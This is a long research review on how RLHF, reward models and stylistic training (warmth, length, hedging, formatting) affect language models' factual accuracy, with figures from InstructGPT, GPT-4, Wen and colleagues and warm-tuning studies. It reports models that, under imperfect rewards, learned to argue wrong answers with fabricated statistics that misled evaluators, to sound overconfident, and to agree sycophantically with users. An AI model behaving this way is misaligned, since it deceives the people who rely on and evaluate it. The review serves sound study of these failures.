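Google recommends first checking whether a judge gives the same answer the same score each time. That can reveal random error, but a judge that always favors bold text would pass. The next step is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. For example, if 95 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all of them, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time without catching a single error. A common measure of corrected agreement is

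κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance agreement here is also 95%, so κ is zero.

The guidance also suggests using separate judges for qualities such as factual accuracy and tone, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately with data based on one overall preference, and found weaker format biases in the dataset with separate scores. They suggest that the separate scores may be the reason, but the datasets also differed in other ways.

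Google recommends having at least two models judge the same answer and looking for disagreements. This works best when the judges have different weaknesses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with emojis 86.8% of the time, and Skywork-Critic, another automated judge, did so 97.3% of the time. A developer who used this pair would usually see them agree and might never discover the bias.

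## Experiments that train on overall preference

Training against a biased reward model can make answers longer and more heavily formatted, but most of the experiments that showed this didn't check whether the answers stayed true. Other researchers have measured accuracy before and after training on overall preference, a single judgment of which answer is better. This training made OpenAI's early models more truthful. In a later experiment, it barely improved accuracy but made people much more likely to accept the models' mistakes.

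### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) compared InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3, and with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate example answers. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

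They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table shows results for the largest models, along with their scores on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test.

| Model | True | True and informative | SQuADv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 64.3 |
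| Trained on examples only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 57.7 |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% | 43.7 |
| RLHF with pre-training text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 59.9 |

Imitating examples almost doubled the share of true answers, but many of these contained very little information. Nearly all the gain in answers that were both true and informative came with RLHF.

InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores are too high, according to a 2022 post by Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the test. (Hilton also worked on InstructGPT.) The scores came from an automated judge, a copy of GPT-3 trained on human ratings. The judge predicted people's verdicts about 90% of the time for earlier models, but InstructGPT wrote in a different style. It often opened with a hedge such as "It is difficult to say definitively", and hedged answers in the judge's training data had tended to be true. The judge could therefore rate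 an InstructGPT answer as true even when the hedge made no sense. People who rated a random sample of the answers gave lower scores.

RLHF also lowered reading comprehension scores. Mixing some of the original pre-training text into the training recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2. It recovered much less on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage, where InstructGPT scored 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Some of this loss may come from style, because both tests are scored by how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a correct answer loses points if it is written as a full sentence.

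When the task was to stick to a supplied text, however, InstructGPT made up information more often than the model trained only on examples, according to a chart in the paper that combines results from models of all sizes. The same kind of preference data therefore seems to have helped InstructGPT reject myths while making it somewhat more likely to add things that weren't in the source. One possible reason is that raters liked fuller answers and didn't always check them against the text.

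### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

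Even the evaluation instructions allowed a much more helpful answer to be rated above a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was something like medicine or law. This rule is sensible for choosing an answer to send to a customer, but a model trained under it can be rewarded for answers with small errors if they are useful enough.

InstructGPT became more truthful even though its raters had put truthfulness second to helpfulness. The two goals rarely conflict on a question about coughing and heart attacks, since a false answer isn't helpful. OpenAI also generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, a rule much like the one Google dropped for GlobalLogic's raters in 2024. Nobody has measured how much this rule contributed to InstructGPT's accuracy.

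Instructions to raters can also have side effects. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the reward model to favor hedging in general. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The model also sometimes accepted false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described the theories of "some experts", then added that there was no hard evidence for them. The researchers think this happened because the training prompts contained too few false premises.

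### GPT-4 and calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described further gains a year later. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal test of avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher on avoiding claims that a supplied text didn't support. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 specifically to make things up less often, using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in its pre-training, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from human feedback.

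A better test compares GPT-4 with itself before and after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints OpenAI's graphs of this comparison and says that post-training reduced false statements but made the model's calibration worse. The graphs come from a multiple-choice test, so they show how well the model's probabilities for the options matched its accuracy, but not how honestly it describes its confidence in ordinary prose.

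Training can make a model more accurate but less calibrated even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose a model answers many questions that each have two options, and on each question it gives one option with 70% probability and the other with 30%. If the more probable option is correct on 70% of the questions, the model is well calibrated, and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of its answers are correct. If training raises the probability of the same option to 95%, then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of its answers are correct. Accuracy rises because the model gives the less probable option less often, but the model is now overconfident, since the option it gives with 95% probability is still correct on only 70% of the questions.

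### Rewards for sounding certain

Reward models can also make a language model express too much confidence in its answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to the ends of answers from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for testing reward models. One version of the experiment gave the better answer a low confidence score, from 0 to 3, and the worse answer a high one. Another showed a reward model the same answer twice, once with a high score and once with a low one.

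The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score, both for good answers, where high confidence is reasonable, and for bad answers, where it makes the error worse. Since the two copies were otherwise identical, better content can't explain the preference. The researchers suggest that this bias may explain why models trained with RLHF are overconfident. People who rate assertive answers as more accurate could plausibly pass such a bias on to a reward model, though the experiment didn't trace its source.

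A little mathematics shows why the bias matters. Let c be the confidence that a model states, from 0 to 1, and p its actual chance of being right. If the reward model adds a bonus proportional to c, the model always earns the most by stating complete confidence, whatever p is. Now suppose the reward is

1 − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is then 1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), so it is highest when c equals p, and the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. But a developer can only use this reward if somebody, or some program, finds out whether the answer is right.

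### Training models to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes answers more correct or only more convincing. They used tasks with known correct answers:

- In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B twice, once against a reward model based on people's untimed judgments of such arguments, and once against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.
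- In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. In both tasks, a correct decision earned more money than a wrong one.

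| Training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

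Training mostly improved the models' arguments for wrong answers. Before training, a response might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. On one question about open-access journals, the trained model's response included fabricated economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree with its answer.

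The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, and most individual evaluators got worse, including 90% of those judging programs. But the statistical evidence for programming is borderline (p = 0.049) because that group had only ten people. When the researchers trained models directly on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the original models were able to improve, and the imperfect reward is the most likely reason they didn't.

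### How close this is to commercial training

Some parts of the experiment match ordinary industry practice. The researchers used a standard RLHF algorithm, and companies use Chatbot Arena votes to evaluate and train models. The three-minute time limit is also realistic, since some of Google's raters had deadlines that short.

However, the reading task was unusually hard to check. At 250 words a minute, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of it in the time allowed. Many questions people ask a chatbot are much easier to check. The model also had to argue for one of the two answers and couldn't say it was unsure.

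The models were small and are now old. Each was trained on one narrow task, whereas a company trains on many kinds of prompts, can collect new ratings when a model starts to exploit the old ones, and can use programs to check mathematics and code. In the programming task, the training reward didn't come from human ratings, although it correlated with an evaluator's judgments nearly as strongly (0.59) as another evaluator's judgments did (0.63).

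For these reasons, the size of the effect is a poor guide to commercial models, but the mechanism is harder to dismiss. Giving raters more time may not solve the problem, because the reward model based on untimed judgments increased accepted errors about as much as the one based on Arena votes. Wen and colleagues suggest studying feedback that is more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong.

### Newer experiments

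*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found that preference training can lower accuracy. The experiment started with a model that had learned new material through further pre-training and was about 56% accurate. It then trained the model on synthetic preference data designed to favor factual answers. With ordinary DPO, using the settings from the original DPO paper, accuracy never returned to its starting level, and the best version scored 52.8%. A method that corrected for style reached 59.2%.

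Style bias explains only about half of the gap between these two results. When the researchers removed only the style correction from their method, accuracy was 55.8%, roughly where the model had started. The remaining difference came from other changes, such as gentler training. Training for too long also lowered scores. At the original learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, both methods ended about six points below their best scores. At half that rate, the corrected method lost only 1.2 points.

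The improvement over the starting model was 3.0 points, and results typically varied by 1.75 points between training runs, so the improvement is less certain than the harm from ordinary DPO. The preferences also didn't come from human raters. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn style instead of facts from data meant to improve its accuracy if the better answers also differ in style.

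*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a related problem with length. Answers with higher factual precision tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained with DPO to prefer them can learn to write much less without becoming better informed. To avoid this, the researchers used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10% and whose factual precision differed by more than 0.1. Ratings of overall quality often have the opposite effect on length, since raters tend to choose longer answers.

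### When overall preference improves accuracy

These results are less contradictory than they look. Consider a question with one correct answer and one wrong answer, and let v be the share of raters who choose the correct one. Combining the Bradley–Terry formula with the ideal solution to the RLHF problem gives

new odds of a correct answer = old odds × (v / (1 − v))^(1/β).

Training raises accuracy on this question if v is above one half and lowers it if v is below one half. A small β magnifies the effect.

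Suppose the wrong answer is better written, so raters who can't check the facts choose the correct answer only 40% of the time. The table shows what happens to a model that starts out correct half the time, with β at 0.1.

| Raters who can check the facts | How often they choose the correct answer | Share of all choices that are correct | Model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 55% | 88% |
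| 30% | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 12% |

The middle row could describe raters who notice the error but put helpfulness first, as instructed. The last row could describe raters with a harder subject or a shorter deadline. Fairly small changes in the raters' work turn a large gain into a large loss.

Real training is less extreme, because a reward model learns from many questions at once and has to predict the raters' verdict on each. This can improve factual precision if the model learns from easy questions to score careful answers higher and does the same on hard ones, but it can reduce precision if the model learns from hard questions to reward confident wording and then rewards it on easy ones too.

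The evidence fits reasonably well with the first condition, that raters must be able to check the claim. InstructGPT became better at rejecting popular myths, which OpenAI's raters could look up, whereas Wen and colleagues' models became better at misleading evaluators who couldn't read the whole passage. The evidence that instructions matter is weaker. InstructGPT's hedging suggests that they do, but none of these experiments changed only what raters were told to prioritize.

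The effect of training also depends on whether the model has already learned the fact. If the model in the top row started with a 0.1% chance of answering correctly, the same training would raise its accuracy to only 0.7%. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% as much computing power and data as pre-training.

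Results for different sizes of InstructGPT give this idea limited support. OpenAI trained all of them against reward models of the same size. The share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose from 28.4% to 71.2% for the largest model but fell from 31.2% to 29.7% for the smallest, which presumably knew less. However, RLHF without pre-training text mixed in raised the smallest model's share to 54.6%, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

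When a model lacks the information to answer a question, its most accurate response is usually "I don't know". Raters may not reward this, since those in the study by Hosking and colleagues penalized refusals more heavily than factual errors. If raters can't tell that a confident guess is wrong, they will often prefer it to "I don't know", and training will encourage guessing on the questions where the model has the least information.

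Telling a model to be more cautious can make its answers true more often but informative less often. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the plain RLHF version's share of true answers rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. The version with pre-training text mixed in got worse on both measures.

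## Experiments that train on style alone

Ratings of overall quality mix style with substance, so training on them doesn't isolate the effect of style. Researchers can separate the two by rewriting a set of training answers in a new tone while keeping the claims the same, then training a model on them and checking whether it still gets its facts right. They can also ask a trained model for shorter or longer answers. Only some of these changes make a model less accurate.

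### Is post-training mostly style?

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training. If style training only changes how the model presents those facts, a friendly model should be right as often as a blunt one.

Many researchers held a version of this view in 2023. The *LIMA* paper called it the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pre-training supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and later training teaches it which format to use with people. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) offered evidence by comparing the tokens that models ranked first, before and after instruction tuning and RLHF, at each position in an answer. At most positions, the top token was the same. The differences mainly involved stylistic tokens, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and tuning had more effect near the start of an answer.

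But changing a few tokens can make a true answer false. If someone asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, changing the first word from "No" to "Yes" makes the answer false, and the rest of the answer will probably be consistent with that word.

Lambert says preference tuning is largely about style, but he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis as an account of post-training in general. One of his examples is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the post-training. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on reasoning tests. This kind of training has grown a great deal since 2023, so the older token counts are a poor guide to current models.

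Lambert also thinks that style is hard to separate from information. He shows how a Tülu 3 model answered the question "What is RLHF?" before and after preference tuning. The later answer contains similar information but is longer and has more lists. It also has a new list item that calls inverse reinforcement learning a technique used in RLHF, although it is usually a separate method that infers goals from behavior. One pair of answers proves little, but lists give a model more places to make claims.

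### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human evaluators rated these models well because they wrote fluently, confidently and with a clear structure, but their factual accuracy was much weaker than their style. On Natural Questions, models trained to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks did no better than before that training, and some did worse. More imitation data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's.

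The training answers contained ChatGPT's facts as well as its style, so the models could have learned both. Style was probably easier to learn because it appears in every answer, while a particular fact may appear in only one. A model trained to copy confident answers on subjects it knows little about may also learn to sound confident regardless of what it knows. These models are long obsolete, but they showed that human approval can rise substantially without any gain in knowledge.

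### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only the tone. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers to sound warmer. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy of each answer, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites.

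They then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: two sizes of Llama, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. The models answered 500 questions from each of three datasets, TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular myths) and MedQA (medical knowledge), and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o scored the answers, and people checked a sample of its scores.

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The rise was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain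 questions.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a press release about the study, includes an example about the moon landings. The original model's answer was that the landings were authentic and the evidence was overwhelming. The warm model's answer was that "there are lots of differing opinions out there" and that some people had doubts. Each statement in the warm answer is more or less true, so a claim-by-claim check like FActScore might give it a perfect score. The answer is still bad because it leaves the user thinking the question is open.

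The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on a set of mathematics problems, so the training hadn't simply erased their knowledge. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people often sound warm by not contradicting others, so a model that learns warm wording may also learn to avoid disagreeing.

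### The cold control

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from a 3-point rise in errors to a 13-point drop. They had significantly lower error rates than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions.

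Only the warm style made the models consistently less accurate, so the direction of the style change seems to matter. If the conversations or the fine-tuning process had caused the errors, the cold models should have made more errors too.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A cold style may also be closer to how the models already wrote, so cold training may have changed them less. And the researchers trained the cold version of GPT-4o more gently than the warm one because its training was less stable.

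Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations themselves cause much of the decline. They trained three small models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with the original answers and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly.

| Model and test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
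|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |

Every model scored worse on both tests after training, even when the answers kept their original tone. Training on warm answers lowered scores more than training on the originals in only two of the six rows, both by four points, which could be due to chance with 500 questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual test questions.

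Both findings could hold for the models tested. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their models had around 8 billion parameters, while the cold models Ibrahim and colleagues trained were all much larger. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of Llama 8B, the one model that also lost general knowledge. The conversations may therefore explain part of that model's decline, but they are a weaker explanation for the larger models, where cold training on the same conversations did little harm.

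Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test questions, with GPT-4o writing every answer in a warm tone. The TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek did not change, and Qwen's fell by two or three points. Scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points for the three models. When the training answers were warm only for emotional support, and firm or direct elsewhere, all three models scored higher on MASK than the versions trained only on warm answers.

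A warm tone therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on plain questions if the training data is otherwise suitable. The larger danger is that the model will agree when a user pushes it toward a false answer. Evidence about emotional messages is more mixed. Adding emotional text to TriviaQA questions lowered the accuracy of the original Llama and DeepSeek models by about four points each. It lowered the accuracy of the warm Llama model by five points and the warm DeepSeek model by one, so warm training didn't clearly make the models more sensitive to emotional text.

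Instructions about tone can also affect accuracy without any training. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a general instruction to be warm, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The best TriviaQA score came from a prompt that asked for warmth with emotional content and directness with factual content. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructions to be warm could increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

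### How length lowers precision

A longer answer usually makes more claims, which can raise recall and lower precision. Suppose a complete answer needs 40 facts, a short answer has 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and a longer answer has 32 true and 8 false. The longer answer has higher recall (0.80 versus 0.45) but lower precision (0.80 versus 0.90).

Of the 20 extra claims, 14 are true and 6 are false, so only 70% are true. Adding claims lowers precision whenever the new claims are less accurate than the existing ones.

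A rater who rewards detail will prefer the longer answer, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a rater gives one point for each claim that seems true and subtracts c points for each error they notice. If they notice a share q of the errors, they will prefer the longer answer when

14 + 6(1 − q) > 6qc.

A rater who notices every error prefers the shorter answer only if they deduct more than about 2.3 points for an error. For a rater who notices a quarter of the errors, the threshold is about 12 points. Even a rater who strongly dislikes errors may therefore prefer the longer answer, which has four times as many.

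In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for descriptions of different lengths and measured their factual precision with an automated check like FActScore. The check also searched Google for claims that Wikipedia didn't support, and it agreed with human checkers on 89% of claims.

| Subject | Precision at about 100 words | Precision at about 500 words |
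|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 183 people | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus | 98.1% | 96.9% |

These drops are much smaller than the one in the example above. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biographies contain almost five times as many true claims. Many readers would accept losing four points of precision for that, but a reader who needs one correct date might not.

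Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that early errors cause later ones. They put false details, such as a wrong date of birth, into the first sentence of a biography and let the model continue. The following sentences were 91.2% precise, compared with 90.8% after an unaltered first sentence, so errors didn't build up. Another was that the model gets less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, but new material was about as accurate however much text came before it.

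The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well, fit best. The model's precision fell more when it kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Training a model to write more may therefore do the most harm on obscure subjects, where it has few reliable facts to add.

Other studies have compared long and short answers without controlling their length, and the results conflict. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that incorrect answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than correct ones, while Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly fewer errors in longer answers. These comparisons can't show that length changes accuracy, since a model may ramble when it lacks the relevant information or write more when it has a lot of it.

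### When short answers do worse

Even if extra claims lower precision, asking for a short answer can make a model more likely to accept a falsehood in the question. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models with neutral instructions and with instructions to be brief. The instructions to be brief made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

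One question, based on a false story, asked which country planned to deploy elite units to secure French institutions after an election. A model limited to a few words can easily name a country, but correcting the question takes a sentence or two. Here brevity removes the explanation the user needs, whereas in a biography it mostly removes details the model is less sure about.

The same instruction can also affect models very differently. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brief answers cut the median length of large models' answers by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' answers by only 15%. Comparing models under such an instruction therefore also measures how closely each one follows it.

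Length can also help when a problem takes several steps. If a model works through a calculation in its visible answer, asking for only the final number removes the working that might have led it to the right result. Models that reason before answering should lose less accuracy.

Lists and bold type have no comparable reason to change a model's accuracy if the claims stay the same. But training a model to use lists may lead it to add items, and none of these experiments trained a model on lists or bold type alone and then checked its facts. The safest conclusion is that formatting is harmless when it only rearranges an answer, and that a blunt tone needn't reduce accuracy. Warmth is risky when the model needs to disagree with the user, and extra detail is risky when the model has few facts left to add.

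### Hedges and sources

A change of style can change what readers believe even when it leaves every claim intact. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong." A developer who measured only factual precision would miss this effect.

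Other features of style can help readers judge an answer. For example, a model might make 100 claims, 90 of them true, and hedge 20 of them. If 12 of the 20 hedged claims and 78 of the 80 plain ones are true, a hedged claim is 60% likely to be true and a plain one almost 98%, so readers can use the hedges to decide which claims to doubt. If the model instead hedges at random, both kinds of claim are about 90% likely to be true, and the hedges don't help readers. Factual precision is 90% in both cases. Training a model to hedge more often therefore helps readers only if the hedges fall on the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

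Citing sources doesn't require the model to know which of its claims are doubtful, since readers can check for themselves. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can make people more skeptical of what a chatbot tells them. But a citation is useful only if the source supports the claim. Citing a page that merely covers the same subject may make a false claim look well supported.

Raters often score cautious answers lower, as Hosking and colleagues found. If raters also see links as clutter, training on their overall preferences could remove both the cautious wording and the links, so a developer who wants to keep these aids may have to reward them separately.

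## Experiments that reward factual accuracy

Developers can also reward accuracy separately. Raters can mark the false sentences in an answer instead of giving the whole answer one score, or software can check the answer's claims one by one. Many experiments of this kind have reported far fewer false claims. But a model can also earn these rewards by saying less. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently retrained models with five of these methods and found almost no gain.

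### Marking errors sentence by sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared detailed feedback with ordinary preferences in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used T5-large, a model that is tiny and obsolete by current standards. They gave it a question and several passages containing the answer, and it wrote a paragraph in response. Raters had the same passages, so they could check claims without searching for evidence.

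The raters marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked false or unverifiable claims, and noted any information missing from the answer as a whole. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of error and combined the scores:

total reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness.

The factuality model added 1 to the reward for each sentence it judged free of factual errors and subtracted 1 for each of the others. If an answer has nine true sentences and one false one, this method penalizes the false sentence, whereas a single score for the whole answer wouldn't show which sentence to change.

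For comparison, the same raters also chose the better answer overall from pairs of answers. This took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as the detailed feedback. The table shows the percentage of text that the reward models classified as free of each kind of error.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers (the starting model) | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
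| All 3,853 human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.04 |
| Starting model, then overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Starting model, then three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores favor the last model, because it was trained with the same reward models that produced them. But when raters marked errors in the models' answers to 200 test questions, they also found the fewest factual errors in that model's answers.

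Ordinary preference training also greatly reduced factual errors in the human evaluation, although the answers became more irrelevant and repetitive. The drop in errors is consistent with the idea that overall preferences improve accuracy when raters can check the facts. These raters had the evidence in front of them and had instructions to base their choice on all the errors they could find.

Detailed feedback was also easier to learn from. The reward model for factuality classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the one for overall preference predicted only 57.2% of the raters' choices, not far above chance. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The raters also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

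When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward and kept the rewards for relevance and completeness, the model mostly stopped using the passages it was given. The share of sentences judged factual fell to 64.0%, compared with 82.5% with all three rewards and 73.5% for the starting model on the same questions. Training a model to be relevant and complete can therefore make it less accurate if the reward doesn't also depend on accuracy.

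Halving the weight on relevance, from 0.4 to 0.2, made answers about 46% longer and raised the share of sentences judged factual from 76.0% to 86.0%. The model was copying more text from the passages, which were a reliable source. When a model writes from memory instead, longer answers are usually less precise.

### Building preferences from fact checks

Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one short biography. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, therefore created preference data without human raters:

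1. Sample several answers to each question. They used ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims.
3. Score each claim. One version of the method checks it against Wikipedia, using FActScore. The other needs no source and uses the model's own confidence. It turns the claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and samples 20 answers from the model. If 15 of them say the cello and no other answer is as common, the score is 0.75.
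4. Average the scores for each answer. In every pair of answers to the same question, label the one with the higher average as the winner. Ten biographies make 45 pairs.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The table shows what share of the claims made by different versions of Llama 2 7B were false, for people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data.

| Version | Biographies | Medical answers |
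|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Trained only on example answers | 29.9% | 36.5% |
| Preferences based on the model's confidence | 15.4% | 29.6% |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 10.5% | 21.7% |

Training with Wikipedia checks produced error rates 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers than those of the RLHF model, Llama-2-Chat. The comparison is a little unfair because Llama-2-Chat is a general chatbot, while Tian and colleagues trained their models for these two tasks. When they applied the Wikipedia method to Llama-2-Chat, its error rates fell less, to 16.9% for biographies and 31.8% for medical answers.

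The improvement didn't come mainly from shorter answers. False claims per biography fell from Llama-2-Chat's 6.4 to 2.0, while true claims fell only from 19.0 to 17.1. In medical answers, true claims rose from 9.6 to 12.5.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to build the training data and to measure the results, so they also paid people to check answers from an older Llama model. For biographies, accuracy rose by about 26 points in the human check and 25 points when measured with FActScore. For medical answers, the gains were 18 and 27 points. The training improved accuracy in both cases, but the FActScore measurement was too high for the medical answers.

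Training for accuracy also had an unintended effect on style. GPT-4 judged the answers after training less conversational than those before it for 77.5% of a small sample of questions.

The confidence method is useful because it works on subjects without a good reference text. It can train a model to leave out claims it has low confidence in, but if the model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times, the method scores that answer as reliable.

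### How true answers can teach a model to make things up

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which training a model on more accurate text made it less accurate. Giving Llama 2 7B retrieved documents raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But after the model was trained to write biographies like these without the documents, its score was 35.7%. Training it instead on biographies it had written from memory, which contained more errors, resulted in a score of 37.9%.

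Preference training made the problem worse. When the document-based biographies were marked as preferred and the model's own as rejected, the score dropped to 23.5%, with almost 35 false claims per biography. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to state unfamiliar things, with or without any basis, because the preferred answers contained facts it didn't know. If this is right, a rater who carefully writes a correct answer can still make a model less accurate.

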